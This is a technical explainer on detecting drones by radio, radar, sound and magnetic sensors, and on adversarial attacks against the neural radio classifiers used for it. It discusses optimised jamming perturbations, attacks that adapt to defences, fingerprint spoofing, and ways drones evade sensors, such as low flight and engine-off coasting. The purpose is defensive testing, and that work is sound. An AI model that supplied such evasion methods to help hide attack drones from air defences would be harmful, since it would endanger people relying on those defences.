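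A later study, *SATversary* (Smailes, Köhler and colleagues, 2025), used real radio hardware to attack a published system that recognises the transmitters of Iridium communication satellites. Signals passed between two software-defined radios through a channel emulator, a device that reproduces fading and reflections without broadcasting anything. An optimised jamming signal with a thousandth of the victim's power caused an error rate of 50%.

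They also trained a GAN to remove the attacking radio's own fingerprint from its transmissions, then used the GAN's discriminator as a defence. It detected spoofed and replayed messages with high accuracy, even from previously unseen radios, and needed recordings from only one genuine transmitter. That would suit a site where only a single inspection drone needs to be verified. But an adversary who obtained the discriminator could train a new generator against it, so the developer should do that first.

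Smailes and colleagues also found that if such a system gradually replaces its stored reference signals with newly accepted ones, an attacker can shift the references step by step until the system accepts the attacker's own radio. A drone classifier that retrains itself on signals from the field could have the same weakness.

### Detecting a perturbed signal

Instead of resisting a perturbation, a system can try to notice it. Kokalj-Filipovic and Miller proposed two statistical tests for this in 2019. One uses the ratio of a signal's peak power to its average power:

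PAPR = max|x|² / mean|x|²

Each modulation has its own typical range of values, and a perturbation shifts it. Distance weakens the peak and the average equally, so the ratio should survive transmission better than the amplitude does. The other test uses the entropy of the classifier's output probabilities,

H = −Σ pᵢ · log pᵢ

which is near zero when the network is sure of one label and rises as it becomes undecided. (The printed formula lacks the minus sign, which does not affect the test.) Clean signals produced confident answers, and perturbed ones were spread widely between labels.

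Both tests compare a group of suspect signals with a group of genuine ones. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test finds the largest gap between the two cumulative distributions and gives a p-value, the chance of a gap at least that large if both groups came from the same source. With 200 signals in each group, the power ratio gave p-values below 0.0001 for three of the four modulations and 0.014 for the densest. With 50 per group, it missed the attack on the densest modulation. It also gave a p-value of 0.0044 for two groups of genuine signals of the simplest modulation, which would be a false alarm at a 1% limit. Entropy separated clean from perturbed signals in every case, even with 50 signals per group.

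Neither test works on a single clip, and the evidence comes from synthetic signals that were never transmitted. Kokalj-Filipovic and Miller expected the entropy test to behave differently over the air, because the radio path also lowers a network's confidence. A weak perturbation probably changes the power ratio of a drone's video link very little, because the link combines many narrow carriers and its power already fluctuates almost like noise.

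The bigger problem is an adaptive attacker, who designs the attack around the defence. The 2019 perturbations left the network undecided because they were not designed to avoid this. An attacker who knows about the entropy test can aim for a confident wrong answer, and one who knows about the power ratio can limit the peaks. Zhang, Zhong and colleagues (2024) write in *Filtered Randomized Smoothing* that most defences without a mathematical guarantee eventually fail against stronger adaptive attacks.

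The attack on drone detectors repeated a short pattern 16 times within each clip, so a defender could look for it by comparing the clip with a delayed copy of itself. If the drone's own signal does not repeat at the same interval, a pattern with a tenth of that signal's power would stand out by about 90 standard deviations, or nearly 30 if the signal fills only a tenth of the band. This test would detect this particular attack very well, but an adversary who knew about it could keep changing the pattern. Nobody has published how much that would weaken the attack.

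More recent detectors work inside the classifier and judge one signal at a time. *Vision Transformer with Adversarial Indicator Token against Adversarial Attacks* (2025) describes a network that learns, during adversarial training, both to identify which of 11 modulations a signal uses and to detect whether the input has been perturbed. *A Neural Rejection System Against Universal Adversarial Perturbations in Radio Signal Classification* (Zhang, Lambotharan and colleagues, 2025) reports the most useful test, on a simpler design. A second classifier uses the network's internal features to score each label, and the system rejects the signal if no score reaches a threshold.

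The researchers computed a new universal perturbation against the complete system, counting it as successful only if it produced both a wrong label and a score above the threshold. Even so, the defended system was almost 20% more accurate than the undefended network was under a white-box attack computed against that network. In this comparison, the perturbation had as much power as the noise and was 10 decibels below the signal, the same signal-to-perturbation ratio as in the drone attack. However, the defended system also rejected 10% of the clean signals it would otherwise have classified correctly. If it rejected ordinary signals at that rate, a site processing 48,000 clips an hour would get 4,800 false warnings an hour.

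A confidence threshold cannot correct a model that has learned the wrong features. *An Adversarial-Driven Experimental Study on Deep Learning for RF Fingerprinting* (2025) found that networks trained on raw signals fail to separate the transmitter's fingerprint from its surroundings. When conditions changed, the networks often misidentified a given device as the same other device each time. An outsider could exploit this as a back door, and confidence thresholds alone did not prevent it.

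When the classifier rejects a signal, the software should report possible interference with a drone's signal, and staff should point another sensor in that direction. Discarding the signal as corrupt could mean missing a real drone.

### Randomised smoothing and its guarantee

Randomised smoothing offers a guarantee against every perturbation up to a certain size, including those from an attacker who knows the whole system. The system makes many copies of a clip, adds fresh random noise to each, classifies them all, and reports the most common label. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (2019) applied the method to standard collections of photographs. If the top label has a probability of at least p among the noisy copies, no perturbation shorter than

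R = σ · Φ⁻¹(p)

can change the result. Here σ is the standard deviation of the noise added to each number, and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function, which is 0 at p = 0.5 and 2.326 at p = 0.99. The length of a perturbation is the square root of the sum of its squared values, so it grows with the number of samples.

That growth makes the guarantee useless for the drone detectors, whose clips contained 1,048,576 I/Q samples each. If the drone's average power is 1, a perturbation 10 decibels below it has a power of 0.1 per sample and a total length of

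√(1,048,576 × 0.1) ≈ 324

Certifying the label at p = 0.99 requires a σ of at least 324/2.326, or about 139. The noise is added to both I and Q, so its power is 2 × 139², about 39,000 times the drone's, or 46 decibels above it. The classifier would have to name the drone correctly in 99% of the noisy copies. When Glüge and colleagues tested networks on drone signals, accuracy fell to near chance with noise 20 decibels above the signal.

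Shorter clips need less noise, as the same calculation shows:

| I/Q samples in the clip | Noise needed, relative to the signal |
|---|---|
| 128 | 7 dB above |
| 1,024 | 16 dB above |
| 100,000 | 36 dB above |
| 1,048,576 | 46 dB above |

But a shorter clip also gives the classifier less information for recognising a drone. Even if a network could be right 99% of the time on full-length clips with noise 12 decibels above the signal, which is a generous assumption, the guarantee would cover only perturbations at least 44 decibels below the drone's signal. That limit is about 2,400 times weaker than the attack the guarantee has to cover.

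Using more noisy copies hardly helps. Even if all 10,000 copies got the same label, so that the system could use p = 0.9993 with 99.9% confidence, the noise would still have to be 43 decibels above the signal. Each clip lasts less than nine milliseconds, so certifying every clip as it arrives would take more than a million classifications a second.

Smoothing has looked better on modulation classifiers because their clips are short and the certified perturbations are tiny. Zhang, Zhong and colleagues used clips of 128 samples and found the best balance at σ = 0.001, but they also call this number the variance, whereas σ usually denotes the standard deviation. If it is the standard deviation, they could certify a radius of at most 0.0032 with their 10,000 copies, which is less than the smallest attack budget they tested, 0.005. If it is the variance, the limit is about 0.10.

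One defence combined smoothing with a low-pass filter, because most of the signals tested sat at low frequencies while the perturbations spread across the band. This raised accuracy under attack by 18 to 19% on average. It did not help with one modulation whose signal lay mostly outside the frequencies the filter passes, and a drone that hops across the whole band would cause the same problem. An attacker who knows the filter can also keep the perturbation within those frequencies.

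Kim and colleagues used only 20 noisy copies. For one attacked signal, 14 copies got the right label and 6 got the attacker's. Chance alone would produce a split at least that uneven 11.5% of the time, so the system gave no answer. For another signal, all 20 copies got the right label. The paper calls that result certified with 95% confidence, but that confidence applies to which label wins the vote. By the formula above, 20 unanimous copies support a radius of only about 1.1σ.

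Smoothing can also be applied to the spectrogram, which as an image of 224 by 224 pixels has far fewer numbers than the waveform, but *Representation Matters in Randomized Smoothing for Audio Classification* (2026) warns against reporting the result as robustness of the waveform. A certified change in pixels does not correspond to a fixed amount of radio power, especially on a logarithmic scale, where a very weak signal can greatly change a dark pixel. *Position* (2025) argues more generally that certified robustness does not yet mean that a model is secure. Adding noise and taking a vote may still help in practice, but testers should then attack smoothing as they would any other defence.

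### Attacking the defended classifier

A fair test starts with an attacker who has the defence. The tester computes the perturbation through every stage, from the I/Q samples through any denoiser or filter to the final decision. If the system also has a detector for abnormal signals, the attack has to satisfy both parts at once, by making this as small as possible:

E[ s(x + h∗δ_τ + n) + λ · a(x + h∗δ_τ + n) ]

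Here s is the defended classifier's score for the drone, a is the detector's alarm score, and λ sets the balance between them. The tester should try several values of λ. If the defence adds random noise, the average must also be taken over that noise, or the attack will be tuned to a single draw of it.

Some results suggest that an attack has failed for computational reasons and that the defence may be weaker than it looks. One is accuracy that levels off as the attack's power increases, since enough power should eventually hide the drone. Another is a white-box attack that does worse than one carried over from another model. In the denoising experiment, AutoAttack, a combination of four attack methods, did less damage than plain PGD at every strength when t was 0.85, which is a reason to repeat the test with the denoiser inside the attack.

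The recordings must be new as well. The developer must train the defence on one set, the attacker must compute the perturbation from another, and the test must use a third. Each recording must belong entirely to one set to prevent recording leakage. The test set should include drones and sites that were not in the defence's training data, because a denoiser or rejection rule may treat anything new as an attack.

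In over-the-air tests, the tester can compare the defended and undefended models on the same signals, since both can process the same I/Q recordings. At each position, the tester records the drone four times: alone, with the perturbation computed against the undefended model, with the perturbation computed against the defended model, and with noise of matching power and spectrum. Running both models on all four recordings shows whether the defence stops the attack computed against the defended model or only the one computed against the undefended model.

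The defence changes the scores, so each model needs its own alarm threshold, set on separate background recordings so that all the models give the same number of false alarms per hour.

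## Combining radio with other sensors

Retraining cannot help a radio classifier find a drone that transmits nothing, such as one controlled through a fibre-optic cable. Other sensors can still detect that drone because it reflects radar waves, gives off heat and makes noise. They can also detect a drone whose radio signal an adversary has hidden with interference, and they can expose a phantom drone made only of radio signals, because it produces no radar echo, heat or noise. However, an adversary can deceive or blind each of these sensors too.

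### What a false radio signal leaves unchanged

Radar transmits a radio wave and times the echo to work out an object's distance. The review *Intelligent Multimodal Multi-Sensor Fusion-Based UAV Identification, Localization, and Countermeasures* (2025) describes radar as long-range, accurate at tracking and unaffected by light or weather. Cameras record shape, texture and heat, while microphones pick up the regular hum of propellers, a sound birds don't make.

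| Sensor | What it measures | What can blind it | What can deceive it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Radar | Position, speed, movement of the propellers | Hills, buildings, very low flight | Birds, reflectors on decoys |
| Camera | Shape, texture, heat | Cloud, obstacles | Decoys, bird-shaped drones |
| Microphone | Sound of propellers or engine | Wind, traffic, distance, a stopped engine | An altered engine note, a loudspeaker |
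| Magnetic sensor | Changing currents in electric motors | Distance (tests went no further than 15 metres) | Probably other electric motors |

The US Federal Aviation Administration's *Attachment 3 UAS Detection Technical Considerations* treats radar and radio as primary sources because they can raise an alert on their own for an operator to investigate. Cameras and microphones typically confirm the alert. However, a confirming sensor can share the first sensor's weakness. According to Nucum's *Machine learning classification of drones, birds, and bird-like drones* (2025), both radars and cameras can confuse drones with birds, and drones built to look like birds make the problem worse.

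### Sound, echoes and magnetic fields from the motors

In Ukraine, microphones often provide the first warning of a drone. Euronews' *A drón leplezheti magát, de a légcsavarja elárulja* ("A drone may disguise itself, but its propeller gives it away", 2026) describes microphone networks that detect approaching drones and direct cameras and air defence units towards them. The method works on drones that resist radio jamming, and companies are now building products that use it.

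Each blade of a propeller pushes a pulse of air as it passes, so the sound has a basic frequency of

f = B · n

where B is the number of blades and n is the number of turns per second. A two-bladed propeller turning 100 times a second produces a tone at 200 hertz, with weaker tones at 400, 600 and so on. Software can look for this evenly spaced comb in the spectrum. Hackaday's *Open Source Acoustic Drone Detection* (2026) describes a small detector, VolAnti, that does so for blade rates between 70 and 2,000 hertz, using four microphones. Its designer, Agam Rossen, found that a common way of removing background noise would also remove a drone that arrived and then hovered, because its steady sound became part of the background. He therefore runs four detection methods in parallel, one of which leaves the background in.

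The range of acoustic sensors depends heavily on how loud the drone is. *Acoustic Drone Package Delivery Detection* (2026) cites an experiment with cheap microphones in which accuracy started at 99% but fell to 70% at 100 metres, and wind noise above 54 decibels significantly impaired detection. The piston engine of a Shahed is much louder. Militarnyi's *NATO Shows Interest in Ukrainian Acoustic Detection Networks for Air Defense* gives a range of up to 5 kilometres for stations of the Ukrainian network Zvook, which use half-metre curved mirrors to focus the sound. A station costs about $500. A larger network, Sky Fortress, has 14,000 sensors, according to UNITED24 Media's *Sky Fortress*.

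Several stations together can locate the source. If a sound reaches two of them at times t₁ and t₂, the distances r₁ and r₂ to the drone satisfy

r₁ − r₂ = c · (t₁ − t₂)

where c is the speed of sound, about 343 metres per second. A one-second difference means that the drone was 343 metres closer to one station than to the other, which places it on a curve. More stations add more curves, and the drone is where they cross. A single loudspeaker playing engine noise would appear at its own fixed position on the ground, so it would fool a network less easily than a lone microphone.

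Radar can detect propellers as well. The blades move faster than the aircraft and add their own Doppler shifts to the echo, a pattern called micro-Doppler:

f_d = 2v · f_c / c

Here v is the speed towards the radar, f_c is the radar's frequency and c is now the speed of light. At 3.35 gigahertz, a drone approaching at 10 metres per second shifts the echo by about 220 hertz, and a blade tip moving at 100 metres per second shifts it by about 2,200 hertz. *μDopplerTag* (2026) adds tags to cooperating drones so that a neural network can recognise them from the pattern of these shifts. A site could use these tags to confirm the identity of its own inspection drone without trusting any message the drone sends. Outdoors, the echoes were noisier than in an echo-free chamber but kept their structure. However, the drone stayed within 20 metres of the radar and there was hardly any wind.

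Electric motors also produce a weak magnetic field as the currents in their windings change. SecurityLab's *Дрон молчит в эфире, но моторы его предают* (2026) describes a sensor that combines a loop antenna with a neural network. In outdoor tests, it detected three small commercial drones at distances of up to 15 metres with up to 98.52% accuracy. Accuracy fell to 83.5% when the network had to choose between the three models and "no drone". The field of a small source fades with roughly the cube of distance, so at 30 metres it would be about an eighth as strong as at 15 metres. The sensor could guard a doorway or a transformer, but could not give early warning.

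### Quiet final approaches

A propeller sensor works only on drones with turning propellers, and Russia's jet-powered drones have none. The Irish Times' *Russia’s new jet-powered drones are fuelling anxiety in Ukraine* (2026) reports that some people describe their sound as a quieter whoosh or a whistle, and that they reach about 595 kilometres per hour, roughly three times the speed of the older models.

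At that speed, the time sound takes to travel becomes a serious problem. Sound from a drone 5 kilometres away takes almost 15 seconds to reach a station. Militarnyi reports that the data then reach the command system in less than 12 seconds. If that takes the full 12, a propeller drone flying straight towards the station is still 3.5 kilometres away when the warning appears, but a jet drone is only about 600 metres away. There may be even less warning of the jet, because a quieter drone is probably audible over a shorter distance. Stations further out along the route have to provide the warning.

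Russian jet drones shut off their engines before impact and coast for the last part of the flight, presidential adviser Serhii Beskrestnov said in UA.News' *Russian Shaheds Can Attack Silently*. He denied a rumour, circulating in Ukrainian military chat groups in November 2026, that Shaheds had gained an extra electric motor for silent flight. The Institute for the Study of War concluded that coasting may get the jet drones past some of Ukraine's acoustic sensors (Vivdych, 2026, *Silent final approach may let Russian jet drones slip past*). Neither article gives a figure for how often this happens. The tactic doesn't affect detections made earlier in the flight, so it threatens the aim of the last gun to engage the drone more than it threatens early warning.

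Online.UA's *Ukraine has adopted a new strategy to protect the sky from attacks* reports that Russian units have begun to mute or alter the sound of their drones, and that the detection software is adapting quickly. A sound classifier therefore needs to be tested on drone types left out of its training data and against deliberate attacks, just as a radio classifier does.

Radar also has a gap near the ground, where hills, trees and buildings greatly shorten its line of sight. According to UA.News' *The Russians are flying drones at altitudes of up to 70 meters*, no radar can detect drones at 50 to 70 metres, and only sound reveals them. That is probably too strong, because over flat ground with no obstacles, a radar antenna 10 metres high has a line of sight to a drone at 60 metres from about 45 kilometres away, though few places are so flat and empty.

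### Alarming on either sensor or on both

With two sensors, the simplest choices are to raise an alarm when either reports a drone or only when both do. Suppose the radio classifier detects 95% of drones and gives a false alarm in 2% of the periods when no drone is present, while radar detects 90% and gives a false alarm in 5%. Suppose also that their errors are independent.

The "either" rule misses a drone only when both sensors miss it, so it detects

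1 − 0.05 × 0.10 = 99.5%

and gives false alarms in 1 − 0.98 × 0.95 = 6.9% of periods. The "both" rule detects 0.95 × 0.90 = 85.5%, with false alarms in 0.02 × 0.05 = 0.1%. If the system decides once a minute, that is about four false alarms an hour under the "either" rule and one in 17 hours under the "both" rule. Many sites would find the second much easier to live with.

If an attack cuts the radio classifier's detection rate to 5%, the "either" rule still finds 90.5% of drones, almost all of them by radar. The "both" rule finds only 4.5%, fewer than the attacked classifier would find alone. An adversary might instead transmit fake drone signals so that the radio classifier always reports a drone. The "either" rule then always raises an alarm, while the "both" rule raises a false one only when radar does, 5% of the time.

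A rule that resists hiding is therefore open to phantoms, and vice versa. *Drone Detection and Tracking in Real-Time by Fusion of Different Sensing Modalities* (2022) cites a system that combines sound, video and radio with the "either" rule, raising an alarm when any one sensor detects a drone. Its designers considered a missed drone more dangerous than a false alarm. That choice is reasonable unless an attacker sends phantoms, in which case staff will eventually switch the alarm off.

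A third sensor eases the dilemma. The last row below is for a system that adds a camera and raises an alarm when at least two of the three sensors report a drone. The camera detects 85% of drones and gives false alarms in 3% of periods.

| Rule | Drones detected | False alarms | Drones detected when an attack hides them from radio | False alarms when phantoms trigger radio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
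| Radio alone | 95% | 2% | 5% | 100% |
| Radar alone | 90% | 5% | 90% | 5% |
| Either radio or radar | 99.5% | 6.9% | 90.5% | 100% |
| Both radio and radar | 85.5% | 0.1% | 4.5% | 5% |
| Any two of radio, radar and camera | 97.4% | 0.3% | 77.6% | 7.9% |

The two-of-three rule is not the best in any column of the table, but no single attack on radio makes it useless. While radio is under attack, neither two-sensor rule does much better than radar alone. A defender who knew which sensor was under attack could ignore that sensor, and the best way to find out is to keep a good record of past disagreements between the sensors.

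### When the sensors fail together

These figures assume that, for a given drone, whether one sensor misses it has no bearing on whether the other does. A small drone behind a ridge breaks that assumption, because the ridge blocks its transmissions and the radar echo alike. If the miss rates are m₁ and m₂ and the correlation between the misses is ρ, the chance that both sensors miss is

m₁m₂ + ρ · √[ m₁(1 − m₁) · m₂(1 − m₂) ]

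If radar and radio misses are uncorrelated, the "either" rule misses 0.5% of drones. With a moderate correlation of 0.3, it misses about 2.5%, or five times as many. In the worst case, radar misses every drone that radio misses, so adding radar under the "either" rule detects no more drones and only adds false alarms.

Radar and radio can also give false alarms at the same time. If radar gave a false alarm every time radio did, the "both" rule would give a false alarm in 2% of periods rather than 0.1%. Birds do not transmit radio signals, so simultaneous false alarms rarely happen by accident, but an adversary can cause them with a cheap decoy that carries a radar reflector and a radio.

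An adversary can also defeat different kinds of sensor in one flight. Beskrestnov warns of very low approaches along with the stopped engines, and asks mobile gun crews to take account of both. A jet drone could escape radio, radar and microphones together if it flew a programmed route without transmitting, came in below radar coverage and shut off its engine. Multiplying the miss rates from separate tests would badly underestimate the chance that all three sensors miss it.

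Testers should therefore count joint misses directly, by recording the same flights with all sensors. To show with 95% confidence that two sensors jointly miss less than 0.5% of drones, they would need about 600 independent passes with no joint misses. They can learn more from fewer flights by choosing hard ones, such as flights that are low, distant, behind buildings, or in wind or cloud.

### Measured results from combined sensors

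Designers can combine the sensors' raw data, the features that each network extracts, or the final decisions. The "either" and "both" rules combine final decisions, which are easy to check but leave out much of the information in the sensor data. For example, a radio score just below the threshold and a faint hum from the same direction might together be good evidence of a drone, but each would count as "no drone".

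Published results generally favour combining sensors, at least on ordinary signals. *Advance and Refinement* (2024), a review, cites a classifier that combined radio and sound features and was about 91% accurate when the noise was ten times as strong as the signal. *Radar and Acoustic Sensor Fusion using a Transformer Encoder* (2025) reports a gain from combining radar with a directional microphone outdoors. For tracking, *Fusion of Cellular ISAC and Passive RF Sensing for UAV Detection* (2025) found that spread-out radio sensors worked well at different ranges and in different geometries from a radar. A second sensor helps most when the two differ in this way.

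Combined sensors perform differently when the data are poor. *TRIDENT* (2025) tested pairs of sensors on recordings with added noise, merging the decisions of separate networks. Sound and video together found 98.5% of drones but also gave false alarms for 88.5% of the clips without one. Video and radio gave only 1.5% false alarms but found only 57.6% of drones. Even without an attack, sound and video erred towards false alarms, as an "either" rule can, while video and radio erred towards missed drones, as a "both" rule can.

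The result for sound and video is worse than the paper's accuracy figure of 66.8% suggests. The detection and false alarm rates imply that about 64% of the clips contained drones, so a system that always answered "drone" would have scored about 64%. Another pair did considerably better, detecting 75.7% of drones with 11.0% false alarms.

Many projects cannot measure how well fusion works because the recordings for each sensor come from different sources. *DroneShield-AI* (2026) built a system for radio, sound and images from three public datasets that different teams had collected separately. Its revised version gives no accuracy for the combination because the three sensors never recorded the same drone at the same time. The sound network alone scored 98.12%, but four simple statistics of each clip were enough to reach 93.25%, because the clips without drones came from unrelated collections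 of environmental noise. A buyer who sees an accuracy figure for a fused system should ask whether its sensors recorded the same flights.

Fusion can also combine evidence from different layers of one radio link. Huang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Securing UAV Communications by Fusing Cross-Layer Fingerprints*, built SecureLink, which checks a drone after it presents a valid digital certificate, in case the certificate was stolen. SecureLink uses two fingerprints. One is the pattern of small phase errors that the drone's transmitter leaves in its Wi-Fi signal. The other comes from flaws in the drone's motion and pressure sensors, which slightly distort the readings it sends to the ground. A neural network merges the two, and a further step rejects combinations unlike those of any registered drone.

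The researchers collected about 12 hours of data from 22 drones, 20 of them of one model. SecureLink identified known drones with 98.61% accuracy, and with 97.54% accuracy when two unregistered drones tried to impersonate them. It was at least 29% more accurate than single-layer methods. Its true negative rate in the impersonation test was 96.95%, so it accepted about 3% of the claims it should have rejected.

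However, both fingerprints arrive over the drone's own link, so they are not independent in the way that radar and radio are. The sensor readings are sent as data in a message, and the threat model covers an impostor who uses a stolen certificate but not one who also replays genuine readings. SecureLink can make an identity check more reliable, but it cannot detect a drone whose signal the receiver misses.

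### What to do when sensors disagree

The system has to establish that two readings concern the same object before treating them as a conflict. Huang and colleagues point out that matching a radio link to an echo, an image or a sound is difficult, especially with several drones in the air. Timing also causes false conflicts. Sound takes 15 seconds to travel 5 kilometres, and a fast jet drone moves 2.4 kilometres in that time. The software should compare the sound with the drone's radar position at the moment the sound was made.

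Small differences are normal even after such corrections. In The Kyiv Independent's *With Kyiv's air defense crews as they race to keep up* (2026), a command post gives gun crews a drone's direction, altitude and distance, and the crews then search for it with their own equipment. They allow for a gap between the reported and actual positions, so they don't conclude that the drone is absent when it isn't exactly where reported. Cloud can also hide it from their thermal camera.

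A system that weighs evidence automatically can make that mistake. With the rates in the example, a radar detection multiplies the odds of a drone by 0.90/0.05, or 18. Silence from the radio classifier multiplies them by 0.05/0.98, or about 0.05. Together they multiply the odds by 0.92, so the classifier's silence completely cancels the radar detection.

That calculation assumes that every drone transmits normally. If the defender expects a fifth of drones to be hidden from radio, and the classifier detects only 5% of those, the classifier's average detection rate falls to 77%. Silence now multiplies the odds by 0.23/0.98, and the combined factor becomes 4.2. The same two readings, which provided no evidence before, are now a good reason to look again. Because nobody knows the right fraction in advance, the system should not let one silent or failed sensor close a track.

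The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) encourages operators of critical sites to set procedures for suspicious flights in CISA's *Suspicious Unmanned Aircraft System Activity Guidance* (2025). Resilience Media (2026) reports that the agency also wants drone alerts to feed into a site's existing incident procedures, with detection as one layer among several. Such a procedure can list the likely disagreements and the measurement that would best settle each one:

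| Disagreement | Possible explanations | Next measurement |
|---|---|---|
| Radio reports a drone, radar does not | A controller with no aircraft, a phantom, a drone too low for the radar | The signal's direction, then a camera pointed along it |
| Radar reports an object, radio does not | A bird, a drone that transmits nothing, a drone hidden by interference | A camera, a microphone or the propellers' echoes |
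| A microphone reports a drone, radar does not | A low drone, machinery, a loudspeaker | More microphones to locate the source |
| Remote ID and radar give different positions | A false position, a measurement error, two aircraft | Signal strength at several receivers, and a search of both places |

While staff wait for that measurement, the track should stay open, with separate entries for whether an object exists, what it is and whether its claimed identity is true. A failed identity check should change only the last entry. If every sensor loses the object, the system should keep predicting its position and widen the search area. After ten seconds, a jet drone could be anywhere within about 1.7 kilometres of where it was last detected. Staff can close the track when a sensor positively identifies the object as harmless, or when sensors that could have detected the drone (unlike a camera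 pointed into cloud) have searched the whole area and found nothing.

Staff should log every disagreement between sensors, with the time, raw recordings, weather and eventual explanation, even when the object turned out to be a bird. The log can reveal an attack that no single event would. Suppose radar and a camera confirm 20 drones in a week, and the radio classifier misses five of them. If its usual miss rate is 5% and misses are independent, five or more would occur only about once in 400 such weeks. Staff should then suspect interference, a new type of drone or a faulty receiver, and give less weight to the absence of radio detections until they know the cause.
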